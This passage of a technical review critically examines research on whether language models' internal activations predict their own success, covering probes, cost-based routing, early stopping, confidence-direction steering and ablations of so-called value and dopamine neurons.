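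But the labels still differ in quality. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5, an estimate from five rollouts has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 50 rollouts. Five rollouts also hide differences among easy problems. The model succeeds on all five 59 percent of the time if its true rate is 0.90, and 90 percent of the time if its true rate is 0.98, so two such problems often get the same label. This lowers the correlation that even a perfect forecast could achieve, especially at high effort, where most problems are easy for the model. Some of the gap between 0.83 and 0.40 therefore comes from measurement error.

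### The drop at higher reasoning effort

Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on MATH, a large set of competition problems, from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. The linear probe's AUROC for majority-vote success didn't fall on MATH, but its average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, an invitational exam, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. These results therefore don't show that better reasoning makes success harder to predict from the model's activations.

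| Problems | Accuracy, low → high effort | Linear AUROC, low → high | Nonlinear AUROC, high | Approximate failures in training data, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.823 | 800 → 480 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.610 | 480 → 270 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.858 | 230 → 20 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 → 0.691 | 0.691 | 250 → 100 |

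(The last column multiplies the size of each training set by the model's failure rate on that kind of problem. The AIME probe learned from earlier years' exams.)

About four-fifths of the headline fall comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The model failed two of them at high effort, so an AUROC of 0.375 means that the probe correctly ranked 21 of the 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem. Two failures are far too few to support a claim about what reasoning does to activations. The AMC result is much firmer because it rests on 2,975 test problems, with almost 500 failures at high effort. The AUROC still fell by 0.10 there, so there is a fall to explain, but it is smaller than the headline figure.

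Having too few failures in the training data would explain this pattern well. The probe kept its accuracy on MATH, where it still had about 480 failed problems to train on, and lost more accuracy on the sets with fewer failures. Four sets can't prove this explanation, since they also differ in other ways. A direct test would be to retrain the low-effort AMC probe on only 100 failures and see whether it also drops to about 0.69.

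Success may also depend more on how the reasoning goes in each attempt. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a success rate of 95 percent, and half are hard, with a rate of 25 percent. A perfect forecast of those rates would predict single attempts with an AUROC of 0.86. If more reasoning raises the rate on the hard problems to 75 percent, overall accuracy rises from 60 to 85 percent, close to the change on AMC, but the AUROC of a perfect forecast falls to 0.70. It falls because more of the remaining failures are chance failures on problems the model usually solves, which can't be predicted from the question.

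One result seems to count against this. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) probed Qwen3-8B after only four tokens of reasoning on MATH and predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84, which would mean that the rest of the reasoning has little effect on the outcome. However, he chose equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a probe can score well on such a mixture by telling the two apart. On the hard problems alone, the AUROC was 0.72. He also stopped every solution at 512 tokens, which left the model little room to recover from a bad start, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model reasons at length.

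The idea that the signal survives in nonlinear form has the least support. A small neural network trained on the same activations averaged 0.76 at high effort, against 0.64 for the linear probe, but the whole gain comes from the two failed AIME problems. On MATH and GSM8K the network did worse than the linear probe. On AMC the paper lists identical AUROCs for both probes at all three effort levels, which looks like a copying error, so those figures don't help the comparison. When the researchers used the network to predict the AMC success rate instead, its correlation at high effort was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. This doesn't show that the information is gone, because a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can easily overfit 640 training problems.

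### Routing by probe

Even an imperfect forecast can save money if it helps to decide which model should answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the researchers built a router with five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. Each option i had its own probe, which gave an estimated chance of success p̂ᵢ. The router chose the option with the highest value of

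p̂ᵢ − λ·ĉᵢ,

where ĉᵢ is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much cost matters.

With λ at 0.1, the router solved 92.1 percent of the MATH test problems for $12.56. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the most expensive option, solved 92.0 percent for $40.00, so the router matched it at about 70 percent lower cost. Most of the saving comes from avoiding high effort, since medium effort on every problem solved 91.4 percent for $11.78. The forecasts add 0.7 percentage points for another $0.78. They are more useful when only accuracy counts (λ at zero), where the router solved 93.1 percent, more than any single option, for $26.18.

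In each of these routing setups, an outside program reads the forecast and acts on it. None of the models changes its own behavior in response to a low forecast, so routing has no bearing on test 5.

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along its human-difficulty direction. Steering toward "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate on 500 MATH problems. But without steering, the model sometimes repeated a single word until it reached its output limit, so steering may have helped simply by stopping this repetition. The direction also came from human difficulty ratings, not from the model's own success.

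### Whose success the probes predict

To pass test 2, a probe has to detect more than the question's difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes the same distinction between a model's awareness of the question and its awareness of itself.

To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models with the same architecture but different pretraining data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average forecast was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's forecast was higher on the questions it got right, but only by about 0.06.

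The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions seems to come from the deeper layers. A model's own activations gave no benefit in the early layers but a growing one from about the tenth layer onward, which is what we would expect if the probe were detecting whether the model had recalled the fact. In mathematics, a model's own activations gave no consistent benefit at any depth. On one set of grade-school problems, other models' activations gave better forecasts at most depths.

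Operators who route questions between commercial models often can't see those models' activations. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on the activations of open models and used them to forecast the success of closed ones. Using activations from Qwen3.5-122B, they predicted whether GPT-5 would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.84, and whether Claude Sonnet 4 would with an AUROC of 0.91. The GPT-5 predictor can't have been detecting GPT-5's own estimate of its chances, because it used only Qwen's activations. For open models, another model's activations could predict success better than the model's own.

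Activations still contain more information than an ordinary text embedding does. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) chose a model for each new question by looking up which models had done well on the 100 most similar past questions. When they measured similarity with text embeddings and tested on an unfamiliar type of task, this method did no better than always using the single best model. Using activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead improved the results on both of their benchmarks. This may be partly because the activations more often matched questions with the same answer format. Answer format helps to choose among models, but it is a property of the question, not of the model reading it.

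On AMC problems, the GPT-OSS-20B success probe predicted the model's results better than human difficulty ratings did at every effort level. This is the best evidence for a model-specific forecast in mathematics, and the falling agreement with human ratings, from a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.45, also supports it. Both findings rule out a probe that only tracks how hard people find a problem. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each effort level, on that level's results. The same pattern could appear if each probe gave different weights to a fixed set of facts about the question, such as its topic and the number of steps it needs.

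So the case for test 2 is weak in mathematics and modest for factual recall. A stronger test would train one probe with the model at low reasoning effort, then apply it unchanged to the same problems at high effort. If the activations contain an estimate of the model's own chance of success, the probe's scores should rise most on the problems the model can solve only with extra reasoning.

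## Predicting correctness while the model is still reasoning

A forecast made from the question alone gives every attempt at that question the same score. Once the model has begun to reason, its activations can also reflect how the current attempt is going, such as whether the model has made a mistake. But they may also reflect an answer the model has already written, so each experiment below has to be classified as either forecasting correctness or verifying an existing answer.

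### Chunks and their labels

Reasoning models usually reach an answer, write something like "wait", and then check it or try another approach. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted how often this happens in three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per reasoning trace, but about 87 percent of traces contained only one distinct answer.

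In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each reasoning trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a keyword such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each chunk and compare it with the known solution. They then merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one, so each chunk has one intermediate answer, labeled correct or incorrect.

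A probe trained on chunk labels learns to predict whether the nearest answer is correct, rather than the value at that point, which is the expected final reward. If a model writes a wrong answer in its second chunk but goes on to correct it seven times out of ten, the label is "incorrect" while the value is 0.7. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains probes on rollout rates, the share of continuations from a given point that reach the right answer, which do estimate value.

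### Judging an answer the model has just given

Zhang and colleagues read the last-layer activation on the last token of each chunk, using either a linear probe or a very small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. They tested six models on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. The answer is already in the text by the last token of a chunk, so these results are about verifying an answer the model has already written.

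Five of the six models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned smaller models to imitate R1's written solutions. The smaller models never received a reward for their own answers during this fine-tuning. Of the six models, only QwQ-32B was trained by reinforcement learning.

For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The probe for the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters exceeded 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Calibration was mostly good. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between the score and the share that were correct. It was 0.10 or lower in 21 of the 24 model-dataset combinations. Calibration could be much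 worse on unfamiliar problems. The Llama probe trained on MATH still ranked AIME answers fairly well (AUROC 0.76), but its calibration error there was 0.28.

The results for QwQ-32B, the only reinforcement-tuned model in the experiment, are less consistent. Its probe reached 83 percent accuracy on GSM8K by classifying nearly every answer as correct. A probe trained on its MATH activations had an AUROC of 0.87 on AIME but only 0.55 on GSM8K, the weakest transfer in the experiment. Transfer from MATH to GSM8K gave 0.82 to 0.89 in the five distilled models, which were trained to imitate a reinforcement-tuned model. The best evidence in this experiment therefore comes from models that were not themselves reinforcement-tuned.

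Long reasoning may matter more than reward for the correctness signal. The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, than in the distilled Llama model. But the chat model wrote one short solution per problem, so the two models' probes were also trained on different kinds of text.

None of these scores controls for the question. If most traces repeat a single answer, most chunks in a trace share a label, and a probe can score well by recognizing which questions the model gets right. Bulut predicts that the reported scores would fall substantially if they were adjusted for a question-only baseline and compared within each question.

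### Reading ahead within a chunk

Zhang and colleagues also probed the paragraphs leading up to each answer, using the distilled Llama model on MATH. The probe's accuracy in predicting whether the coming answer would be correct was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through these paragraphs, 69 percent at the halfway point, 74 percent just before the end and 79 percent at the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

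The early figures are lower than they look, because about 77 percent of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct. Always guessing "correct" would probably have beaten the probe a tenth of the way in. (The training procedure gave wrong answers extra weight, which discourages that guess and can lower raw accuracy.)

Many of these readings may not be forecasts. The test traces averaged about seven chunks. If they repeated their answers as often as the traces that Cheng and colleagues counted, the same answer had usually appeared four times by halfway through the fifth chunk, and the probe could have been verifying it. Only readings from the first chunk are clearly forecasts, but the published curve combines readings from all chunks.

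### Stopping early

An outside program can use a calibrated score to decide when to end the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues stopped the distilled Llama model at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, the model used 24 percent fewer tokens on MATH and got 88.2 percent of the problems right, compared with 88.6 percent when it ran to the end. At 0.9, it used 19 percent fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks was clearly worse, with about 82.5 percent correct, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe at the same number of tokens. This is verification, because the program can stop only at an answer the model has already produced.

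They conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is right but fails to use this information efficiently. The long reasoning traces don't quite establish that failure. If training rewards only the final answer, extra checking isn't penalized, so even a model that acted on its expected reward would have no incentive to stop. A model trained to imitate such traces would also learn to keep checking.

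### The first few tokens

David probed much earlier and found an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, which is certainly too early for the model to be verifying an answer. But Qwen3-8B solved 85 percent of the easy problems in David's mixture and 32 percent of the hard ones, so knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of 0.77. David's baselines, next-token uncertainty and length, reached 0.59 at best after eight tokens, but neither measures difficulty well.

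The 512-token limit cut off 566 of the 1,500 traces, and only about 620 answers were wrong in total. Many of the answers marked wrong may therefore be unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting which problems take a long time.

The probe's AUROC fell at later positions, which David attributes to a selection effect. All 1,500 traces are still running after four tokens, but after several hundred, the easy ones have mostly finished and the hard ones remain. The remaining traces differ less in difficulty, so they are harder for the probe to tell apart, and its AUROC can fall even if the activations are as informative as before. Within the easy and hard halves, the AUROC stayed roughly level.

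Following the same traces throughout removes the selection effect. When Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a distilled Qwen model, the set of attempts stayed fixed for the first 128 tokens, but the pooled AUROC still fell from 0.849 after four tokens to 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 from 32 onward. Among attempts at the same problem, the probe stayed at chance up to 512 tokens. He attributes the drop to information from the prompt that remains in the first few tokens and fades as the model writes. If so, the probe at four tokens is still predicting correctness from the question alone.

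Bulut also tested two other small models, with the analysis fixed in advance. A baseline of human difficulty ratings, topic and simple text statistics predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including token uncertainty and the geometry of the hidden states, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate effect is still possible.

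### Two attempts at the same question

Kirin's experiments on Ouro-RLTT, the looped model, have the strictest controls of any in this section. Kirin first probed the text up to the line where the model gives its final answer, and mistakenly took this for a forecast. In a later check of 1,557 answers to logic questions, 56 percent had already stated the correct conclusion before that line.

The revised test uses only text with no answer in it. Each question lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and cut them all at the longest length that left at least 75 percent of the training answers uncommitted to a conclusion, which was 48 tokens. Kirin also wrote a detector to remove any answers that had committed before the cut. Kirin set these rules before generating the data. Because every answer is cut at the same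 length, the probe can't use length to predict correctness.

On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, but a baseline that used only the prompt length and the number of reasoning steps the proof needed reached 0.686. Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the proof depth, the number of rules and which option was correct. Kirin also trained two language models to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens of visible text.

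| Predictor on the second set | AUROC across questions | Correct attempt ranked higher, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both of these together | 0.734 | 69% |
| DeBERTa reading the text | 0.701 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B reading the text | 0.651 | 62% |

Across questions, the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which just includes zero. When Kirin varied an arbitrary detail of how the software divides the data, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 runs. The test set contained only 59 wrong answers.

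The last column of the table compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74 percent of 73 such pairs, drawn from 43 questions, with an interval of 64 to 83 percent. Across all 237 pairs in the data, the rate was 71 percent when each attempt was scored by a probe that had not seen its question.

Haste might explain these results. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt committed to its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the rest, so it seems to have picked up early signs that the model was rushing to a conclusion. Rushing is a property of the attempt rather than the question, and it is related to success, but detecting it is narrower than estimating value. It is also visible in the text, where a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences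 ranked 75 percent of the 73 pairs correctly.

The result has not carried over to other settings. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53 percent of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval that includes chance. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which is Ouro-RLTT before this round of reinforcement learning, it ranked 57 percent of 102 pairs correctly, which is also too few pairs to tell whether it beats chance. The probe's accuracy was about 15 points higher on Ouro-RLTT with the same question set. This is poor evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, because the earlier model spent most of its opening tokens generating more answer options instead of reasoning.

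For test 1, the early signal predicts correctness better than length and token confidence do, but it has not been shown to beat simple facts about the question, and a good reader of the text does as well. For test 3, the evidence is stronger than a question-only probe could provide, but still incomplete. Kirin's probe separates correct from incorrect attempts at one point in the reasoning, whereas a value estimate should usually separate them better as more of the reasoning appears. The critic that Li and colleagues trained did improve this way, with its within-problem score rising from near chance to 0.84. Kirin's within-question score was 63 percent after 16 tokens, peaked at 48 tokens and fell to 61 percent after 128, although the later scores come from a smaller and different group of attempts that had not yet committed to an answer. Sampling continuations from several points in each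 trace would test this directly.

Verification was easier in the same model. Kirin trained other probes to pick the best of several finished answers, using activations from one early layer on each pass through the network. These probes chose a best answer 40 percent of the time on the first pass, 56 percent on the second and 63 percent on the third, compared with 28 percent by chance. Probes trained on Ouro-RLTT worked almost as well on versions of the model from before this reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not create the signal.

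### Questions and failing steps

A model's activations might reveal more about its progress when the model has to state what it is unsure about. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused models partway through math problems and had them ask a question about their own work. A probe read the activations from before and after the question and predicted how often the model would succeed, before anyone had answered the question. The Brier score, the average squared error of the prediction, was 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest. These scores are hard to judge without a base rate, because on a test where 85 percent of the answers are right, predicting 85 percent every time would score about 0.13.

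Luo and colleagues then used the forecasts to decide when to intervene. If the predicted chance of success was low, the model received an answer to its question, usually from another copy of itself, and rewrote the doubtful step. In the most selective version, which also used a separate model to flag weak steps, 51 percent of the interrupted attempts had been heading for a wrong majority answer. This was far above the overall error rate, so the method did pick out attempts that were more likely to fail. But intervening raised accuracy across all interrupted attempts by only 0.2 points. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the 28 problems that the model had got wrong every time, but fell by 14 points on the 135 problems that it had got right every time.

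A related problem is finding the step in an agent transcript that caused a failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave small models the records of failed tasks, probed the activation at the end of each step, and took the highest-scoring step as the cause of the failure. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the right step in 48 percent of the shorter transcripts, compared with 14 percent for the best way of asking the model directly. On 28 long transcripts written by hand, the probe was right on eight (29 percent) and direct asking on two (7 percent).

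The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on labeled failures. The comparison also tests verification of other agents' work, since the model reads the finished record of a task already known to have failed. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can tell that its own attempt is going wrong.

Zheng and colleagues got some of the information into the models' answers. They found attention heads that tended to focus on the failing step and others that contributed most to the answer, then used the step the first group focused on to adjust the second group. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the shorter transcripts from 14 to 30 percent, so the information was in a form the model could use once the two groups were connected.

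### Whether the model stops or backtracks on this basis

Attempts to improve reasoning by steering along a correctness direction have mostly failed. Kirin chose directions in seven ways, and none gave a consistent gain, though the tests were small, the steering was weak and the directions came from older probes. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports that correctness was linearly decodable in compact models trained from scratch on a search task, but steering did not reliably help, even along directions optimized to make correct answers more likely. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds an error signal that can be decoded from the hidden states but cannot be used to improve the reasoning.

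These failures are weak evidence on test 5, because a model could use an estimate of success even if raising that estimate doesn't make it better at mathematics. The relevant behavior is settling on an answer when the estimate goes up and checking again when it goes down.

Cheng and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, then took the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. Adding this confidence direction at the end of a proposed answer cut the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. When they kept steering from an answer in the middle of a reasoning trace, adding the direction led to about four fewer further proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens, while subtracting it led to about five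 more proposals and 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little.

The effects reverse with the sign of the push, which damage to the model wouldn't easily explain. The direction also seems to do more than switch the word "Wait" on or off. A second direction, built from the difference between answers at which the model stopped and answers at which it carried on, changed backtracking about as strongly but barely changed the stated confidence. It was also nearly at right angles to the first.

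Confidence differs from expected success, though. In the two models tuned by reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with stopping even on attempts that ended in a wrong answer (0.36 and 0.58). Raising confidence from the start of the reasoning lowered Olmo's accuracy on AIME from 81 to 76 percent, probably because the model no longer checked early steps that needed checking.

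Without steering, an activation's position along this direction had a correlation with stopping of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3. The correlation was zero in the distilled R1 model, although the direction tracked the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Reinforcement learning might have tied confidence to the decision to stop, but the three models differ in too many other ways to show that. Cheng and colleagues also caution that a direction can control backtracking under steering without playing that role in normal use. In some unsteered traces, the model stopped reasoning and gave an answer despite low confidence. A stronger test would remove the confidence direction from otherwise normal runs and check whether stopping then depends less on confidence.

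## Neurons and features that track value and prediction error

Most probes read thousands of numbers at once, so a good score doesn't show where in the hidden state the prediction is. Xu and colleagues looked for individual coordinates of the hidden state that carry it, which they call neurons. Their "value neurons" predict expected reward. Their "dopamine neurons" predict the TD error, and the name is an analogy to the dopamine signal in the brain, not a claim of a biological match. If they are right, a language model trained without a critic contains two quantities that a critic uses, in few enough neurons for an experimenter to switch off.

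### Training the value probe

Most of the experiments use Qwen-2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters that the SimpleRL-Zoo project tuned by RLVR. The value probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. After each token, it takes the hidden state from one of the model's layers and outputs a predicted reward. Xu and colleagues trained the probe by TD learning, which moves each estimate toward the next one and the last estimate toward the actual reward. They minimized the sum of squared TD errors, with γ set to 0.99999. If the probe outputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 over a short response that turns out to be correct, the TD errors are about +0.1, +0.2 and +0.2, and the loss is about 0.09.

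They prefer TD learning to fitting the final reward directly because a direct fit can rely on fixed properties of the question. TD learning can rely on them too, since a probe that gives a question the same score at every token has almost no TD error until the reward arrives. Their main test also reads the probe on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so it measures a forecast based only on the question.

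### Pruning to one percent of the coordinates

After training, Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe's hidden layer, then removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. The AUROC stayed roughly level even when only 1 percent remained, which is about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates per layer in the 7-billion-parameter model. They found similar results on coding and instruction-following tasks, and in Llama and Phi models.

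This shows that a few coordinates are enough for the prediction, but not that the prediction is concentrated in them. Expected success is a single number, and Xu and colleagues point out that a few coordinates can in principle carry all the information about it. But many different sets of coordinates might each be enough. Fitting new probes to 36 random coordinates, or to the 99 percent left out, would show whether the chosen ones are special, but Xu and colleagues report neither comparison.

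The stability of the coordinates is better evidence. The selected coordinates overlapped more than expected by chance across probes trained on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and ARC (science questions). They also overlapped between probes for two models trained from Qwen-2.5-7B with different reinforcement-learning pipelines. The top 1 percent sets for these two models shared about 14 of 36 coordinates on average, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But a coordinate could also be stable because it serves a general function unrelated to reward.

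### Forecasts from the question

The value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, only slightly above the 0.62 for question length. The AUROC was 0.60 for Cencerrado and colleagues' linear direction, 0.52 for the models' stated confidence, and 0.48 for the probability of the first token. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, question length had a higher AUROC than the neurons on both MATH500 (0.77 versus 0.71) and ARC (0.65 versus 0.63).

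The average lead over question length may be smaller than it looks. Xu and colleagues reported each score at the best of 15 pruning levels and apparently chose that level using the same questions they scored, while question length has no setting to choose. One of the levels was no pruning, so some of the scores may not come from a sparse set. The test sets are also small, since Xu and colleagues held out only a fifth of the data, which for MATH500 is 100 questions. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.7 on that set has a standard error of about 0.06.

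These scores come from layers 2 to 4, very early in the network. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own early activations predicted its success no better than another model's activations did. Scores from such early layers probably reflect the question more than the model's own chances of success, so the value neurons have not passed test 2.

At the last token of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on another problem set, Minerva Math. The answer is already in the text by then, so this is verifying the answer rather than predicting it. Xu and colleagues sampled only one response per question, so different attempts at the same question can't be compared.

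### Setting the value neurons to zero

To test whether the model needs these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. The unchanged model solved 75.2 percent of MATH500. The table gives the accuracy after each ablation.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
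| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Chosen by weight size | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The value neurons clearly matter to the model, but losing a value estimate alone would not explain the size or kind of damage. The soft-optimal identity implies that a policy can choose good tokens without representing the level of expected reward. A model that lost only its estimate of success might stop too early or keep checking a correct answer, but it should still be able to multiply. An accuracy of 1.2 percent suggests that the model lost something that nearly all its mathematical work depends on.

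The next-token probe is a useful control because Xu and colleagues built it the same way as the value probe and changed only what it predicts. It also shows how little we can learn about a model from a probe's weights. Removing the coordinates the probe relied on most did not harm the model, even though the model's only output is next-token predictions.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Setting the layer-2 value neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K and 16.0 on ARC. In two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on PopQA and fell by 3.0 on EntityQuestions. They suggest from this that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

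However, expected reward also varies across factual questions. The model answered 42.6 percent of PopQA correctly, and a value estimate should separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. If the coordinates hold expected reward in general, it is odd that removing them ruins the model's algebra but not its trivia answers. Perhaps an estimate of success matters only when the model has several steps to choose between, but then we would expect the model to choose its steps less well, not to fail at almost everything.

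The length of the answers could also explain the difference. Suppose the ablation adds a 0.2 percent chance, at each token, of an error that makes the final answer wrong. It would then ruin about 1 percent of five-token factual answers and 45 percent of 300-token solutions. Xu and colleagues ran the factual tests only at layer 2, where the ablation did the least damage. Running them at layer 5 would show whether factual recall survives there too.

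Researchers can also find neurons that matter mainly for reasoning without looking for reward. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons selected for arithmetic, logic and code tasks cut performance within that domain by 32 percent. The experimenters also read the ablated models' outputs and found that models without the neurons for physical reasoning still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Reading the outputs of a model without value neurons would show whether it makes poor decisions about when to continue or can't do the mathematics.

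### Large activations and the missing control

Xu and colleagues acknowledge two confounds. Probes trained on different rollouts might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. They call the ablation results preliminary, but write in their conclusion that the experiments "confirm" a specific tie to reward.

Zeroing a large activation also changes the other coordinates, because models like Qwen divide the hidden state by its root-mean-square size before each step of computation. Suppose one coordinate of 3,584 has the value 100 and the rest have values around 1. The root-mean-square size is then about 1.95. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces it to about 1, so after rescaling, every other coordinate is nearly twice as large as it would have been otherwise. The model could fail for this reason even if the large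 coordinate carried no information about the problem.

Some Qwen models have enormous activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. These activations also seem to serve a general function. When *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed them, models no longer showed their usual heavy attention to the first token.

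In their latest version, Xu and colleagues added controls for this at layer 2. Zeroing the coordinates with massive activations raised MATH500 accuracy by only 0.8 points. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between activations, lowered it by 9.4 points, far less than the 38.2 for value neurons. The next-token probe is also evidence against the idea that any probe trained this way just picks out large coordinates. But massive activations first appear at particular layers and then persist through the middle of the network (*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, 2025), so a control at layer 2 may be too early to detect the problem. It also doesn't cover layers 3 and 5, where the value ablation did the most harm.

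A simple control would set each value neuron to its average instead of zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 98 before hard problems and 102 before easy ones, so that only this small difference carries information about success. Setting it to 100 erases that information and hardly disturbs the network, whereas setting it to zero also removes a large constant that later layers may depend on. If accuracy stayed near 75 percent with the averages in place, losing the value information would not explain the collapse. If accuracy still collapsed, the variation in these neurons would matter, but it might reflect something other than expected success.

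Separating those possibilities would require a comparison set of coordinates that are as large and as damaging to general text prediction but don't predict success. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) used such a control for neurons involved in grammar. The control ablation matched the main one in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar. This made it much harder to attribute the grammatical errors to general damage.

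An experimenter could settle the claim by copying the value neurons' activations from a problem the model nearly always solves into a run on one it usually fails. If the model uses these activations as an estimate of success, it should recheck less and settle on an answer sooner, but its arithmetic should stay as accurate. Copying in the opposite direction should make it recheck more. This would be a proper version of test 5, with the same copying done on matched coordinates for comparison.

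Nell Watson carried out an independent, pre-registered replication. Xu and colleagues thank her and say it improved their understanding of the results, but they don't describe her findings.

### The dopamine probe

For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues measured value more directly. They split each response into paragraphs, sampled fresh continuations from the end of each one, and used the share that reached the right answer as the value at that point. The change in this share over a paragraph is that paragraph's estimated TD error. If three of ten continuations succeed before a paragraph and eight of ten succeed after it, the TD error is about +0.5. They trained a second small network to predict these changes from the average activations over the paragraph. Because value changes within an attempt while the question stays the same, this method comes closer to test 3 than the value probe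 does.

They trained and evaluated the probe only on changes larger than 0.3 in either direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the estimated changes, averaged over all layers. With a cutoff of 0.1 the correlation was 0.15, and with a cutoff of 0.4 it was 0.19. These correlations are weak, though some layers must do better than the average. As before, pruning the probe's inputs made little difference.

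The cutoff also makes the task easier. With the small changes removed, the probe can score well just by separating large gains from large losses. A real TD error also has to stay near zero when a paragraph makes no difference, but the evaluation leaves those paragraphs out.

Some of the remaining changes may be noise. If the true chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a paragraph, and the experimenter samples eight continuations each time, the two estimates will still differ by more than 0.3 about 21 percent of the time.

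Xu and colleagues normalized each coordinate by subtracting its average over the whole response and dividing by its standard deviation. The normalized value at the third paragraph therefore depends partly on paragraphs the model hasn't written yet, so the model could not have used it in that form while reasoning.

Their main illustration is coordinate 1,517 in layer 5. On a problem that the model seemed unlikely to solve but did, its activation peaked when the model found a key step and again when it derived the final result. On a problem that the model seemed likely to solve but got wrong, the activation dropped where the reasoning went wrong. They show two similar examples from Minerva Math. We can't tell from four chosen examples how often the coordinate peaks when the model has made no progress.

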